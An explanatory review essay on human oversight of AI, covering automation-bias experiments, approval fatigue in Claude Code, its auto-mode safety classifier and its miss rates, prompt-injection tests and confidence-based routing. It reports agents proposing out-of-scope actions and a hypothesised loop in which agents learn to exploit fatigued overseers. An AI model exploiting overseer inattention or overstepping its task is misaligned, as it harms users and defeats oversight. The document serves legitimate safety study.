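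In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and it deserved 2. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the mark each teacher then gave and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
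| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 22% (0.30 out of 1.38). Only the label differed, so this is good evidence of automation bias. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

The effect is small next to the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had been too harsh, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place, despite having a checklist that gave the answer. Nobody marked the work without a suggested grade, so part of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own marking habits. Still, the results suggest that Zwaan and co-authors are largely right that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that an AI label makes it worse in some cases.

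Goulas and colleagues think the label matters only for harsh marks because teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In separate analyses, they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to how able the grader seemed and 47% to how responsible it seemed. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark and may have been justifying that choice. It also requires the AI label to raise the grader's perceived ability, but teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even in the harsh version.

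The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between subgroups are uncertain, but confidence with technology did not appear to protect teachers from it.

### An AI that failed gradually

A reviewer also needs to notice when a system has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and only 11 were experienced.

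Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

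Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. They did better than the failing AI, but worse than people working unaided. In the first block, when the AI worked well, their involvement lowered accuracy from the AI's 90% to 81%.

The group that classified before seeing the AI's answer shows that people could have caught many of these errors. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly from block to block, but their final accuracy dropped to 52%. Some of them must have given the right answer and then replaced it with the AI's wrong one.

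Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline without a prompt, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Yet someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about 26% of recordings in the first block and 80% in the last. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who classified first, confidence in their own unaided answers also fell, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of its advertised accuracy. If so, telling them to pay closer attention would not have helped much, because they had already listened and disagreed with the AI but decided that they were wrong.

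The experiment has clear limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and real systems seldom go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures could have contributed to the results in the last block, but final accuracy had already dropped below the unaided level in the second block. In a clinic, doctors would know more about the patient but also have less time and more distractions.

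### Rare errors, short deadlines and the cost of overruling

These experiments are weak evidence about fading vigilance, because the AI made errors so often. It was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases in Qazi's trial, 30% of the later mammograms and at least 10% of each block of heart sounds. If a benefits system made one error in 1,000 letters, an officer checking 20 letters a day would see one about every ten weeks. The officer might catch a smaller share of errors than the experiments suggest, but nobody can tell from ordinary work, because the missed errors are unknown.

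*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several signs of the problem. Review time might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when cases become more complex. Reviewers might disagree with the system less often as a session goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. These signs are all ambiguous, since reviewers may also get faster with practice or disagree less because the system has improved.

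Planting known errors is more direct, because the office can count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge staff performance. The monitoring could also become less accurate once reviewers know that the results matter, for example if they learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

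Time pressure can't be the whole explanation either. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. None of these studies varied the time available, so they don't show how many more errors a hurried reviewer would miss.

The personal consequences of overruling a machine are easier to analyse than to measure. They set a threshold like the one for deciding when to pay an applicant, but based on harm to the officer instead of harm to claimants. If A is the harm to the officer from approving a wrong refusal and O is the harm from overturning a right one, overruling the software is in the officer's own interest only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds O / (A + O). An override carries the officer's name, but an officer who approves can put some of the blame on the software, so O may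 well be larger than A. If it is four times as large, the threshold is 80%, and an officer who is 70% sure that the software is wrong has a reason to approve the refusal anyway. Requiring a long form for every override raises the threshold further.

An employer could test for this by making overrides easier, or by penalising both mistakes equally, and seeing whether the catch rate changes. The Greek teachers marked a made-up exercise in a survey and had nothing to lose by changing the mark, yet they left many errors uncorrected. Reviewers can therefore leave an error alone even when correcting it would do them no harm, though fear of personal consequences probably makes matters worse in a real office. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not gain from approving an output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Someone using an AI agent often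 does gain from approving its work, because they want the task finished, but they are also supposed to stop the agent if something looks wrong.

### Do the usual remedies help?

The most intuitive remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it obliges people to think the case through. In the heart-sound study it didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the group that decided first did worse than the group that saw the advice first (52% against 65%). Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, so the evidence is mixed. Deciding first should weaken anchoring, because the first answer is the reviewer's own, but the reviewer can still give up that answer after seeing the machine's.

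Asking doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice may still be worth doing for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that regular unaided judgements might preserve diagnostic skill, though they take extra time. Comparing doctors' answers before and after the advice also shows how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A hospital that tracked disagreements with the AI across all its doctors could notice a failing system sooner than any one doctor could.

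Qazi, Ali and colleagues had more success with cues shown beside the advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

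That is a useful gain, but the cues directed physicians' attention and also gave them a second opinion on which recommendations were wrong, so some of the improvement may come from the three models' error detection rather than from better judgement by the physicians. The researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more confident in it.

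Training did not fully protect the physicians in the first Qazi trial, though it might have reduced the damage; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. General warnings also seem to offer little protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme based on that principle, but the programme will need its own test.

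Over-reliance may also be less common in ordinary clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists had help from a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. But this comparison didn't use planted errors, so it doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

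### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Even a well-designed review could get worse over the years if reviewers lose the skill it depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues sum up her argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it to AI agents.

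The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

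The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. It was observational and had no comparison centres without AI. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a drop. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for that. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

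One of the study's secondary figures is hard to interpret. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the rate before its introduction. This might mean the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. A change in patients or workload that affected every examination could also explain it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers remaining differences between the patient groups a major concern. She also notes that the initial detection rate was low, which makes it harder to apply the results in the United States, where the target is 35%.

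A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
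| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, and practice without AI might restore their performance.

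Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for about three years and also found no decline in unaided detection. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but ordinary experience gained over such a long period could have hidden a loss. These studies all measured the unaided skill that doctors need to catch the AI's mistakes, but none measured how well doctors caught them.

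Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that agents are hard to supervise than that people permanently lose skill. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, and the overseer has to remember what it has already done to judge its next step. Repeated requests for permission also cause approval fatigue, in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from users' own accounts or from studies of activities other than supervising agents, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model.

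Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers use approvals as a sign that an agent is doing well, and may train later versions on them. Tired overseers tend to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. Training on those approvals would favour agents that present their plans that way, whether or not the plans are sound, and overseers would then have even less reason to look closely. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits its overseer's inattention.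 They present this loop as a possibility and suggest testing for it by checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue.

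## What happened when people approved a coding agent's actions one by one?

Users of coding agents approve many similar requests in a row, which makes it easier to study how their vigilance fades. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. A command can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code, such as deleting a database or sending a password to another machine, so developers built these agents to ask for approval first.

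Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The program shows the proposed command and waits for the user to accept or reject it. This puts a human in the loop for every step, and a busy developer may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day.

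Users approved nearly every action the agent proposed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the company's later figure is 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rates to approval fatigue. Many users also turn off the prompts. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode passes most approvals to a second language model, the classifier. Each proposed action goes through a fixed sequence:

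1. The user's own rules apply first, and can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let almost any command through.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder mostly go ahead unchecked, since developers can review and undo those edits later.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project.

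The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again, this time reasoning before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the second check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

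In this design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has opened. The agent therefore can't influence the classifier with a persuasive justification, and malicious text in a web page can't reach it directly. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system resumes asking the user for approval.

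The user is now "on the loop", monitoring the agent and able to intervene, instead of approving each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and its documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### One dangerous command per tester

The main evidence for the change is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

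The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that it allowed. Those four figures are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
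| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer raises the catch rate by 76 percentage points. The reviewer adds 0.6 points to the classifier's own rate, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch.

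Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The errors were therefore correlated, presumably because some commands look harmless to both people and models. Even independent errors would have raised the combined catch rate only to about 90.5%, because the testers caught so few commands overall.

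The experiment is strong evidence about catch rates, but it doesn't cover false corrections, the other half of the error test. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

### Was it fatigue?

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change with session length. These results are better evidence of fading vigilance than the medical experiments could provide, because each dangerous command came in a long run of ordinary ones.

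However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test, where approving a bad command did them no harm and reading every prompt slowed them down.

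People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to keep reading. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these features helped.

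In Yan's experiment, the same participants also blocked about 5.9% of the actions that the task required. Because they caught 59.6% of overreaching actions, their review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than about 9% of the assistant's actions are overreach. The share was well above that in the experiment, but a good agent should overreach much less often.

Developers describe the same loss of attention in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

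In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar drift in reviews of finished code. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, so reviewers may have been right to approve more because the agents' work had improved.

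### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve, change or send back before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

There are good reasons to think people might judge a plan better than a single command. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows best whether that matches what they wanted. The user also sees the plan before the work starts. To judge a single command, the user may need to know what an unfamiliar program does, and the request often interrupts them while they are thinking about something else.

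*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working, and the results fit this explanation. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

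Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, about the same as the 67% of other developers. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

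The gap between 3% and 39% still doesn't prove that people judge plans better, because rejection rates also depend on how often the agent is wrong. If 3% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would reject 3%. Many of the rejected plans may have been sound, since the button for rejecting one is labelled "No, keep planning" and a user might press it to add a requirement or because they have changed their mind. People who ask for a plan are also more likely to want to read it. A fair test would plant known faults in both plans and commands and count how many of those faults people catch in each.

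Yan's experiment also suggests that people don't always decide better in advance. A second group of 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. But these rules covered broad categories, and a plan for one specific task may be easier to judge.

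### How far Anthropic's other evidence goes

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. But even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers' 13.6%, they would catch about 54%, still far below 89%.

The company's comparison of real sessions is much weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly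 requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and if users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious accidents. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published figures.

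Outside companies also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to find attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks switched off. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides very little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

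In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He describes one kind of attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage even when a human or automated reviewer makes a mistake.

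### When the danger depends on what the user meant

Independent researchers had already tested auto mode that spring. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the job were not. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks.

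Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It blocked about 30% of actions whether or not the user had authorised them, so it did no better than chance in these cases. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's much lower miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so 89% is a poor guide to ambiguous cases.

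In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably improve the checkers' decisions.

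The likely reason is that the checkers lacked a fact only the user knew. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't mention that it was allowed to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read.

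When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer authorised actions. The agents then repeated all the tasks with the rules included, and none proposed an out-of-scope action. These results support the idea that people can help most by setting the limits of a task, and they are better evidence for it than the rejection rates. They still overstate what users could achieve, because the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user may not think of a rule until the agent is about to break it.

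Neither test included human reviewers, so they don't show that people would have caught what the checkers missed. The colleague's files might look like any others in a permission prompt, but the person who assigned the task at least knows whose files they meant. Anthropic found the same gap in its own early tests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

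This may be why Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the result of its experiment. It has published no catch rate for developers who check only a few important commands on a system they know well, and that rate is probably higher than 13.6%. In auto mode, users can review selectively by requiring a prompt for chosen commands, such as those that publish code, and leaving the rest to the classifier.

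## Which ways of organising human review have worked?

Requiring approval for only a few chosen commands, as Claude Code's users can, is a simple form of routing. The aim is to spend people's limited attention on the cases where it is most likely to improve the result. In the benefits office, routing would work like this:

1. The software gives each application a score, which may be its confidence in its own answer or an estimate of how risky the case is.
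2. The office sets a threshold, such as 80% confidence.
3. The software decides the applications above the threshold by itself, and officers decide the rest.

Suppose the system is right in a share A of all cases. The office sends a share r of the cases to people, who get a share h of them right, whereas the system would have got a share a of them right. Nothing changes for the other cases, so the overall accuracy after routing is:

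A + r(h − a)

Routing therefore helps only if h is larger than a. If the system is better on average, the score has to track accuracy, so that the system is wrong more often on the cases it passes to people, and people have to be more accurate than the system on those cases. A low confidence score doesn't guarantee that they will be. If a self-employed applicant's case gets a low confidence score because the tax records are missing, an officer with the same file may be no better able to judge it.

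A method called learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, also takes people's accuracy into account. Developers train the software on past cases and people's decisions on them. The training counts the software's error when it decides a case itself and the person's error when it passes the case on. The software can then learn to decide an application itself with only 60% confidence if officers get such applications right only half the time.

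### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested routing by confidence for checking whether AI-written sentences were true. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

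The AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, judged each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave a verdict of "accurate", the confidence score was 61%.

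The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and these raters were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six people rated each sentence on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

With the threshold at 62% confidence, 280 sentences (14.6%) went to people. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

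| AI's confidence | Sentences | Correct if the AI decides everything | Correct with routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 (AI decides) |
| 62% or below | 280 | 169 | 200 (people decide) |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The formula gives the same result. People decided 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, which adds 1.6 points to overall accuracy. If the confidence score had been useless and people had received 280 sentences at random, their majority vote would have been about 7 points less accurate than the AI on them, and overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%.

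Routing also limits how much people can contribute. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was high, which people never saw under this arrangement. Even perfect review of the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. An organisation that relies on routing therefore needs another way to find high-confidence errors, such as checking a random sample of the cases that people would not otherwise review.

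The gain is statistically significant but probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, however. They also needed several people to rate each sentence. In the next round of experiments, individual raters working without help got about 67% of the 280 sentences right, which would put overall accuracy at about 88.7%.

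### Showing the evidence without the verdict

People who review the cases the AI is uncertain about might still benefit from its help. Jain and colleagues compared an unaided group with nine groups that each saw a different form of assistance. Eight saw some combination of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth saw two AI-generated arguments for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one group.

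The results on the 280 uncertain sentences show why the form of assistance matters:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) | 69.8% |

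Showing raters search results and quotes together was the only form of assistance that significantly improved their overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. Raters were shown warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's information could mislead them.

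A likely explanation is that routing changes which parts of the AI's output are worth showing. On the sentences routed to raters, the AI's verdict was little better than chance, but its quotes came word for word from web pages and could help a rater reach either answer. Raters who saw only the evidence had to draw their own conclusions. This fits the earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing once the uncertain statements had been routed to them.

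The opposing arguments didn't help, and raters who saw them were right 64.9% of the time. Those arguments took up twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance, so many raters may have ignored them. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Over-reliance therefore doesn't seem to come only from a lack of incentive.

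To find out what evidence would add to routing, the researchers reran the evidence-only version with more raters per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided routing. But the unaided figure came from the first round, and the rerun let people from the earlier experiments return, so some of the two-point gain may be due to practice.

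A third round suggests that practice matters. Single raters working unaided judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Routing still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%, but adding the evidence raised it only to 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

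The evidence-only display is therefore a good choice for new reviewers, but an office should test it again as its staff gain experience. The improvement also supports Berger and colleagues' argument that single-session experiments underestimate what people can learn. This improvement is a problem for learning to defer, which usually treats people's accuracy as fixed, because a rule the software learned from last year's decisions may send this year's officers the wrong cases.

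The AI in this study dates from 2024. People would probably add much less to the work of a leading 2026 model, as they did in the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provided a much larger test of routing in ordinary medical work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. Researchers in Sweden used the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) to test whether AI could choose which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

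Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each scan with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them.
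4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. For the riskiest 1% of scans, their instructions were to recall her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial's main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening does not find but that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the early results, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main measure in January 2026:

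| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

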